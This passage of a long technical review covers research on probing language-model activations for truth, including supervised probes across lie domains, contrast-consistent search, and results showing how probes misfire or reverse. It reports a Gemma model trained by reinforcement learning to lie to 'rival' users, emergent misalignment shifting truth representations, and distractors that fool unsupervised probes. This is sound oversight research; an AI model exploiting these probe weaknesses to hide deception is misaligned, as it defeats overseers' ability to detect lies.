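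When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best probe for that domain. A shared direction therefore exists, even though training on one domain doesn't find it. But this probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain in the test, so its success is not evidence of transfer to a new kind of lie. The shared direction also can't represent literal truth alone, because it has to score false statements above true ones when the user has asked for dishonesty.

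Some truth directions are specific to one domain and exist alongside the shared one. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. The first direction reached accuracies between 85% and 100% across domains. After removing several shared directions, they still found others that worked well in one domain and performed near chance elsewhere. They call this range from general to specific the truthfulness spectrum. A probe trained on one domain can pick up a mix of general and domain-specific directions, which would explain why some studies report a universal truth direction and others report separate ones.

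The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they will transfer. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, and differences between probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

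Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the first activation has variance 100 while the second has variance 0.01. The probes are nearly opposite by the ordinary cosine (−0.8), but their weighted cosine is 0.998 because almost all variation in the scores comes from the first activation, which both probes weight equally. Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

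That figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' pre-sigmoid scores on the test items. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. Calculating the measure also requires labels from the test domain to train a probe there, so a supervisor can't use it to predict whether a probe will work where no labels exist.

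Sycophancy may be a special case because of how developers train chat models. Probes for the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the Llama 70B and 8B models before chat training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

Directions that classify well across domains also did little to improve answers. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and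 the sycophancy direction alone lowered the log ratio even more. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, but on a different task, in which the model judged a statement given in its prompt.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Honest training examples are also ambiguous, because the true answer is the same as the answer the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that matches letters to bits changes on every trial.

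In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. Labelling by either one therefore produces the same training set and the same probe, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. For example, an AUROC of 0.3 for truth means an AUROC of 0.7 for the prescribed answer.

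If ρ is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, and τ is +1 or −1 for the two values of the bit, the prescribed answer is τρ. This has the same form as the negation case, where the association between city and country was τπ. A probe trained only on allies, where τ and τρ are equal, can combine a direction for τ with one for τρ. On rivals, the two contribute to the probe's output with opposite signs.

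Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals, so its ranking was almost completely reversed. The truth was still readable from the same activations, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals, with truth labels for each, scored 1.000. The reversal did not occur in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals.

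The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from separating the labels. The probe might also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that required the model to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but with these prompts it stayed at chance until layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The delay is evidence against simple copying, although no model in this version of the test lied to rivals reliably.

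Retraining a probe for each condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on allies for each variant scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe, fitted once and then frozen, scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one variant, both probes scored perfectly on held-out allies, so the validation data could not show which to trust, but on the same rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

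Training on both kinds of context is an effective remedy, but it requires labelled examples in which the model is supposed to deceive, and a supervisor has no such examples for a model whose deception nobody has noticed.

### Probe readings under a persona

Role-play can make the expected answer differ from the truth without any training to deceive. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) reports preliminary results for Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models judged 41–89% of that era's false beliefs to be true, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and the truth-probe readings shifted in the same direction.

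Sturgeon and colleagues also found that probe readings lean towards the persona, but they report a smaller effect, with prompted personas barely changing a model's representation of truth. They compared falsehoods that a figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous aether carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Under a persona prompt, the believed falsehoods kept higher probe scores than the rejected ones for all 15 personas.

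More unusually, Ghosh found that removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. Readings from a probe at the position where the model produces its answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but even this probe accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The persona seems to change the probe reading and the answer through largely separate mechanisms. If so, a probe could track a model's role-played falsehoods closely without giving anyone a way to correct them. Ghosh is fairly confident about the shift but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

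Some kinds of training move the representation further than role-play does. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. On their scale from false (0) to true (1), emergent misalignment raised scores in Llama 3.3 70B by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them, compared with 0.05 for the role-play training. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction substantially, so they retrained the probe for each model. The original probe showed shifts at least as large, which is reassuring given Jayabahu's warning about retraining.

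Probes for other properties may have the same weakness. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, so a probe built for the default assistant may work less well the further a model moves from that role.

### Labels that block shortcuts

Truth can also correlate with ordinary features of an answer. If a model's correct answers tend to be short, a probe can learn to detect length instead of truth and still score well on similar questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts by changing what the probe has to predict.

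In one experiment, researchers had a model answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The label is 1 if the added word fits (a correct answer followed by "True" or a wrong answer followed by "False") and 0 otherwise. With all four combinations equally common, half of the short answers have label 1 and half have label 0, so neither answer length nor the added word predicts the label on its own. A successful probe has to combine the added word with some feature of the answer.

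Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural-network probes in this way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on two other sets. For comparison, they trained ordinary binary probes to predict correctness at the end of the answer, with no added word. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | HaluEval, binary | HaluEval, four combinations | PopQA, binary | PopQA, four combinations |
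|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Probes trained on the new labels did better than the binary probes in five of the six transfers. On fresh TriviaQA questions, the binary probes did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not fully explain the better transfer.

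The balancing also does not block every shortcut for a neural-network probe. Suppose 70% of correct answers are short and 70% of wrong ones are long. A probe could predict label 1 for short answers followed by "True" and for long answers followed by "False". It would be right 70% of the time by relying only on the link between correctness and length. A linear probe given only length and the added word could not learn this rule, because the rule depends on the combination of the two. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network probes may be doing something like this. Their linear probes usually transferred less well, though on PopQA all three linear methods beat the neural network for Qwen, and difference in means reached 0.67.

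All these scores are far below those of Ying and colleagues, who obtained 0.95 or higher within each domain. The models here are much smaller, and the probes judge answers that the models wrote themselves instead of tidy statements written for the purpose. PopQA's questions are also about obscure people and things with ambiguous names, so the models often asked for clarification, and the automatic marking counted every such reply as wrong.

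## Unsupervised probes: finding truth through logical consistency

A supervised probe cannot be trained on questions that nobody can label. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in December 2022, relies instead on the rule that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the correct answer to a question. Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model's activations other than truth to satisfy this rule. If they were right, searching for a direction that satisfies it would usually find truth.

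### How CCS works

CCS starts from contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other tasks use other answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. For news articles with several possible topics, Burns and colleagues offered the correct topic and a random wrong one, so building those pairs required labels.

The model reads both versions, and CCS takes the activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between them is the final word. A probe that detected "Yes" would obey the rule perfectly and reveal nothing about truth. CCS therefore subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions:

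$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

Both groups now average zero in every direction, so they no longer form two separate clusters. A linear probe scores each version as before:

$$p_i^+ = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i^+ + b), \qquad p_i^- = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i^- + b)$$

Training looks for the weights and bias that minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all *n* pairs:

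$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\underbrace{(p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big]$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe that gives every statement 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss pushes the lower score in each pair towards 0. The consistency loss is still needed because a probe that gives every statement 0 would have zero confidence loss.

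To answer a question, CCS averages the score for "Yes" with 1 minus the score for "No":

$$\tilde p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\big)$$

It answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The table works through four pairs of scores.

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
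| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training can get stuck in a poor solution, so Burns and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points and, without using labels, kept the probe with the lowest loss.

The combined score is above 0.5 exactly when "Yes" scores higher than "No". As Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, the bias then cancels and the answer depends only on the difference within the pair:

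$$\text{answer "Yes" if} \quad w \cdot (\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-) > 0$$

A pair that scores 0.9 and 0.7 therefore gets the answer "Yes", even though the probe rates both versions as probably true. Fry and colleagues recommend against reading CCS scores as probabilities. They compared the two halves of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose encoder reads the input and whose decoder writes the output. On a set of yes-or-no questions, CCS scores looked much more confident on the encoder's activations than on the decoder's, but accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder.

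### Why the answers have to be balanced

Subtracting the averages is harmless only if about half the correct answers are "Yes". If most are "Yes", the "Yes" group consists mainly of true statements, so subtracting its average also removes some of the truth signal.

Suppose the true version of each question normally sits 2 units above the false one along the truth direction. The difference between "Yes" and "No" is then +2 when the correct answer is "Yes" and −2 when it is "No". If 80% of the correct answers are "Yes", the average difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and subtracting the group averages lowers every difference by that amount. A typical "Yes" question keeps a difference of +0.8, still on the correct side. But a "Yes" question with a weaker difference of +1 ends up at −0.2, so even a probe that had found the truth direction exactly would get it wrong. If every correct answer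 is "Yes" and every difference is +2, the subtraction reduces them all to 0, and the probe has no differences from which to find the truth direction.

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by using labels to balance their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) repeats some of their experiments without that balance. CCS was fairly robust to mild imbalance, but its performance dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on a task about whether one sentence implies another. A supervisor looking for sabotage would probably face a much more lopsided split, because almost all the available code would be harmless. Canavan and colleagues count this kind of imbalance among the main obstacles to using such methods in practice.

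### The sign ambiguity

The loss depends on which two scores a pair receives, but not on whether the "Yes" or "No" version gets the higher one. For example, swapping the scores 0.9 and 0.2 changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the loss at 0.05. When the scores in every pair add up to exactly 1, reversing the signs of the probe's weights and bias swaps them. For every perfectly consistent probe that tracks truth, there is therefore another that tracks falsehood with the same loss, and no number of unlabelled pairs is enough to tell the two apart.

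Burns and colleagues suggest using compound statements to tell which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "Spiders are mammals" in group B. Without labels, we know only that one statement is true and the other false. "Cats are mammals and spiders are mammals" must therefore be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false group. Joining the statements with "or" gives a true statement, which provides a second check. The method requires the model to work out the truth of compound statements and the probe to classify them correctly. Burns and colleagues describe it only as possible in principle and used test labels instead.

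If people can label a few easy questions, they can use those labels to work out which sign of the probe's output means "true". If the probe separates true from false with 70% accuracy and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 15 labelled questions would pick the right sign about 95% of the time. For this to help on the hard questions, the sign would have to stay the same there.

### The 2022 results

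Burns and colleagues tested six models that are now old: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. They used ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, whether one text implies another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% and tested on the rest, and phrased each task in about nine ways. They left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

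CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 83.7% for a supervised probe and 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting, which sets the cut-off to balance the two answers.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot prompting | CCS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | +5.7 |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | +1.7 |
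| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | +4.0 |

T5 accounts for more than half of the total gain. Without it, the average advantage of CCS falls to 1.9 points. The gains were largest for T5 and GPT-J, whose own answers were not far above chance, so CCS may have helped mostly where prompting worked badly. CCS was also less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

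In a test more relevant to oversight, Burns and colleagues checked whether CCS keeps working when a model's output becomes unreliable. They put a list of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that telescopes work by eye beams. UnifiedQA's accuracy under calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and it slightly improved GPT-J's answers. A prefix with *correct* answers had much the same effect on the models, so the drop may come from the strangeness of the prompt rather than from UnifiedQA imitating falsehoods. The result also depended on where Burns and colleagues read the activations. They used UnifiedQA's encoder, but on the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. They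 did not test a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

Another experiment separates CCS from the model's output more cleanly. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and gave it Amazon reviews with no words missing. They also put "positive" or "negative" near the start of the prompt, so that the output at the last token would have little to do with sentiment. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, while their best method using the output reached 71.6%. The activations contained information that was hard to get from the output, although the sentiment of a review is very different from a fact that a model hides.

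### Transfer and small training sets

A probe might succeed by learning a quirk of one dataset. To test for this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Many probes transferred well, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "positive" and "negative". Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets, 0.6 points higher than training on each test dataset separately. Burns and colleagues suspect that easy tasks make good training data because correct and incorrect answers differ more sharply in the activations.

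Transferring the probe to a new task still required a collection of unlabelled pairs from that task, because the researchers subtracted fresh group averages for every new dataset. They also chose the better sign on each test set, so these results do not show that the "true" end of the direction stays the same between tasks.

CCS sometimes worked well with very few pairs, occasionally just one, though single-pair results varied a lot between datasets. In these tests, Burns and colleagues trained on the wording with the best zero-shot accuracy, which they needed labels to identify. Still, a direction that CCS can find from a handful of pairs must be fairly prominent in the activations, so Burns and colleagues tried simpler methods of finding it.

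### Contrast-pair PCA and clustering

Since the answer depends only on the difference within each pair, contrast-pair PCA looks for truth directly in the differences between normalized activations. Like Vicidomini's fitting step, it finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then answers each question according to whether the difference is positive or negative along that direction. The two versions of a question are nearly identical apart from their truth, so truth should account for much of the variation.

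This is closer to CCS than it seems. Let *a* and *b* be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, give the identity that connects the two methods:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b) + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

The variance of the differences is large when the values for both versions vary widely, which resembles confidence, and when one value tends to be high where the other is low, which resembles consistency.

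Variance has a drawback, however. A network could stretch its activations along one direction and shrink them again at the next layer without changing its behaviour, but the stretching would change which direction PCA finds. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried a clustering method that ignores scale. For each direction, it splits the differences at zero and compares the variance within the two sides to the total variance:

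$$L(w) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c \mid c < 0) + \mathrm{Var}(c \mid c \geq 0)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

Here *c* is the position of a difference along the direction *w*. Positions of −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 form two tight clusters and give a loss of 0.005, while evenly spaced positions of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give a loss of 0.4. The method picks the direction with the lowest loss.

PCA reached 70.1% on the five models and clustering 70.2%, only about a point below CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) credits Emmons with pointing out that this implies the contrast pairs account for much of the accuracy and the consistency loss may matter little. Fry and colleagues concluded something similar from their own comparison, where PCA averaged 73%, CCS 71% and random probes 64%. They also found that probes trained with several other losses did about as well as CCS but learned quite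 different directions.

### What the confidence loss does

Schouten and Bloem tested how much each loss in CCS matters by removing one at a time. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B, using five datasets on which CCS worked reliably. With only the confidence loss, average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% across the datasets. With only the consistency loss, it ranged from 60% to 70%, so consistency alone doesn't explain why CCS works on these datasets.

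The confidence loss was originally meant to rule out a probe that scores everything 0.5. If that were all it did, other ways of ruling out such a probe should work equally well. Schouten and Bloem fixed the length of the weights so they could not shrink to zero and removed directions along which the training activations did not vary, but accuracy with the consistency loss alone remained poor.

Their explanation is that many directions are consistent only because the activations barely vary along them. Both versions of every question then score close to 0.5, so the scores add up to about 1 whatever the question. The confidence loss steers CCS away from these directions, but it also biases CCS towards high-variance directions, even if truth lies along a lower-variance one.

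Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary. One version of their method solves

$$\left(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+\right) v = \lambda v$$

where each row of $X_+$ holds the normalized activations for one "Yes" version and the matching row of $X_-$ holds those for "No". The solution with the most negative λ is the direction along which the two versions fall furthest on opposite sides of zero. A pair at 3 and −3 counts for much more than a pair at 0.1 and −0.1, although both are perfectly consistent. The calculation has no random starting point, so it gives the same direction every time.

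This method did about as well as CCS where CCS was reliable, and it avoided some failures of contrast-pair PCA. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA got 51% accuracy on statements about cities, while CCS and the new method got 98% and 99%. PCA's second component reached 97% on these statements, and on number comparisons the good direction was the fourth component. True and false statements can therefore be easy to separate along a direction that doesn't account for most of the variation.

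### CCS on later models

Results on later models depend heavily on the task. In Llama 2 7B, CCS was nearly perfect on number comparisons, translations and cities, and reached 93% on Amazon reviews. On one test of whether one sentence implies another, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across random starting points. On another such test, it averaged 54%.

On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, CCS averaged 59%. Schouten and Bloem found that their own top direction on this dataset tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The contrast pairs varied in sentiment as well as truth, and sentiment was the stronger signal. Their second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

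*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that, even with labels used to pick the best layer and sign, CCS was 67% accurate on school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on judgements about assistants' replies. CCS and contrast-pair PCA are still standard baselines, and Canavan and colleagues used both on Llama 3.1 models.

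### Burns's case for scaling

Burns argued that unsupervised methods are the right kind to develop, though he never claimed that the 2022 version of CCS was ready for use. Supervised training changes when questions exceed human ability, because people can no longer supply correct labels. An unsupervised method works in exactly the same way whether or not people can answer the question. If it succeeds on questions people can answer, that is some evidence that it will succeed on those they can't, where nobody can test it directly.

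The argument works only if a superhuman model represents truth on questions beyond human ability much as current models do on ordinary ones. Burns thinks this is likely. If a prompt lists correct answers to questions that the model can answer but no person can, a good enough text predictor should continue with more correct answers. Keeping track of whether the text so far is true would help it do this.

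Burns considers the unreliability of CCS the least serious of three worries about his own proposal, because further engineering could fix it. CCS sometimes performs at chance and seems less consistent on GPT-style models. He is more concerned that a model could have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences, much as the game-playing system MuZero has superhuman concepts but no language. A probe that reads activations for "this plan is safe" would then find nothing, because the model never evaluates the sentence.

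CCS could still find a "human simulator", a feature that tracks what a person would say, because human answers also follow the rule that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. Burns suspects that current models may represent only something like "what a human would say is true". He hopes that a model has just a few such truth-like features, so that researchers could find them all and then choose between them. Questions beyond human ability could help them choose, because a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50/50 on these questions, while one for the model's own belief should give confident ones.

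That test works only if people recognize when they don't know the answer. In the vault example, a person who sees convincing fake footage is confident that the diamond is safe, so both features would give confident answers and we couldn't tell which one to trust. There may also be more than a few candidates, since *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency rule.

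Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge, agreed with much of this and liked the idea of methods for which human ability is not an important boundary. But he cautioned that the boundary may still matter for the model. Language models learn from text written at human level, which could be why truth is easy to find on human-level questions. If so, success on those questions would be weaker evidence that the methods work on questions that go beyond anything in the text. He wanted to know whether such methods also work on systems like Go-playing networks, which never learn from true sentences.

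Christiano also doubted that the absence of labels was crucial. If truth is a simple direction, a supervised probe that favours simple solutions should find it too. If truth is complicated to read out, unsupervised methods will probably struggle as well. Any available labels should only improve the chances of success, so he saw unsupervised methods as mostly useful for validation. He was unsure whether researchers should train a probe on consistency and check it against labels, or train it on labels and check its answers for consistency.

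## Why logical consistency does not single out truth

CCS reliably finds truth only if few other features give the two halves of a contrast pair confident, opposite scores. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (December 2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any division of questions into two groups can produce perfectly confident, opposite scores. In their experiments, CCS and similar methods picked up whatever feature was most prominent in the activations.

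### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Theorem 1 starts from any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question *q*. The rule need not have anything to do with the correct answer. From it, define a probe that scores the "Yes" version $x^+$ and the "No" version $x^-$ as follows:

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The theorem states that this probe has a CCS loss of zero and answers "Yes" exactly where *h* is 1. The proof takes three steps:

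- The two scores add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero.
- One of the two scores is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero.
- The combined score is ½[*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)], which equals *h*.

For example, suppose we add "Banana" to the end of both versions of two questions and "Shed" to the end of both versions of two others. Let *h* be 1 for Banana and 0 for Shed.

| Question | Correct answer | Last word | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Probe's answer |
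|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are spiders mammals? | No | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing, but its loss is zero, the lowest possible. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and each has a zero-loss probe, though only one of the 16 is correct. A real probe's sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as we like. For example, scores of 0.999 and 0.001 give a loss of one millionth.

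Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes. Take any probe and any set of answers. The theorem states that another probe gives exactly those answers and has the same loss as the original. To build it, find the questions where the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, and replace both scores, *a* and *b*, with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. The consistency loss stays the same:

$$\big[(1-a) + (1-b) - 1\big]^2 = (a + b - 1)^2$$

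The combined score becomes 1 minus its old value, so the answer flips:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-a) + 1 - (1-b)\big] = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a + (1-b)\big]$$

The confidence loss needs a correction first. In its original form it depends only on how close the lower score is to 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which would lower the confidence loss from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version that also counts closeness to 1:

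$$\min(a,\; b,\; 1-a,\; 1-b)^2$$

This gives 0.01 both before and after the change. The correction also removes a downward bias in the original loss. A probe forced to give every statement the same score would do best at 0.4 under the original loss, while 0.4 and 0.6 do equally well under the symmetric version. The theorem's conclusion doesn't really depend on the correction, because swapping *a* and *b* also flips the answer (except in an exact tie) and leaves even the original loss unchanged.

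A low CCS loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth. If CCS does find truth, something other than the low loss must explain it, such as the prompt, the model or how training searches for a probe.

### Which features a linear probe can read

The theorems prove only that these probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe on a model's activations might not be able to express those functions, and that training might not find them.

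Requiring a probe to be linear does little to restrict how it divides the training questions. GPT-J has 4,096 activations per token, each with its own weight in the probe, and Burns and colleagues usually trained on about 600 pairs. A linear probe with that many weights can usually reproduce almost any division of the training questions, but most of these divisions would mean nothing on new questions. Roger found signs of such overfitting in CCS probes, whose loss on test data was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by scoring every statement 0.4. Many of these probes still answered accurately, because the answer depends only on which statement in a pair scores higher.

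A distractor can mislead a probe on new questions only if the activations represent its combination with the answer. The probe has to detect "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", which is an exclusive or (XOR). A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because both versions of a question end in the same word and would get the same score.

Truth in a contrast pair has the same form, since "Yes" is the correct answer to some questions and "No" to others. Let *c* be +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and let *u* be +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed.

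| Feature | Value in the "Yes" version | Value in the "No" version | Can CCS use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | +1 | −1 | No, subtracting the group averages removes it |
| Last word | *u* | *u* | No, it is the same in both versions |
| Truth | *c* | −*c* | Yes |
| Answer word combined with last word | *u* | −*u* | Yes |

Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, proposed that the Banana results arose because language models represent arbitrary combinations like the one in the last row. Samuel Marks ran experiments to prove Shah wrong but found that he was right, as he describes in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024). Marks gave Llama 2 13B statements about cities and their negations, with "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although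 the model had no obvious use for this fact. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activations, and did the same for the unnegated ones, much as CCS does for "Yes" and "No". A linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the combination.

So linear probes can express at least some of the arbitrary features in the theorems. But these combinations were less prominent than the simple features. "Not" appeared in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, while their combination appeared only from the sixth onwards. A reader who ran a similar test on another model, using names and Amazon review sentiment as the two features, reached at most 75% accuracy on the combination, compared with over 90% on each feature separately.

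### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues changed the prompts and compared the resulting probes to find out which features training picks. They used DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and two 11-billion-parameter models, T5 and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Alongside CCS and contrast-pair PCA, they tested k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

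In the random-word experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the unmodified reviews well, but with the added words their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression still classified the reviews well, so sentiment could still be read from the activations, although the paper reports this accuracy only on the regression's own training data.

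The distraction did not always work. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, truth remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla, and PCA and k-means still found it. CCS found truth from some starting points and Banana from others. The distraction also worked less well on the instruction-trained T5. This pattern fits the view that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent, because they succeeded where truth was prominent.

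Real datasets are unlikely to have "Banana" added to them, so the next experiment used a stated opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. It ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". All three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and CCS now did so consistently across starting points. For the instruction-trained T5, a comparable effect required stating Alice's view five times.

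Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, rather than a representation of what Alice believes. Both explanations fit the results equally well. Under the simpler one, *u* in the notation above would stand for Alice's stated view, and the probe would be reading the same kind of combination as with Banana.

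The implicit-opinion experiment removed this shortcut. The task was again to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt also described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies, and the prompt never included Alice's answers to them. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while performing well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on both companies and other topics.

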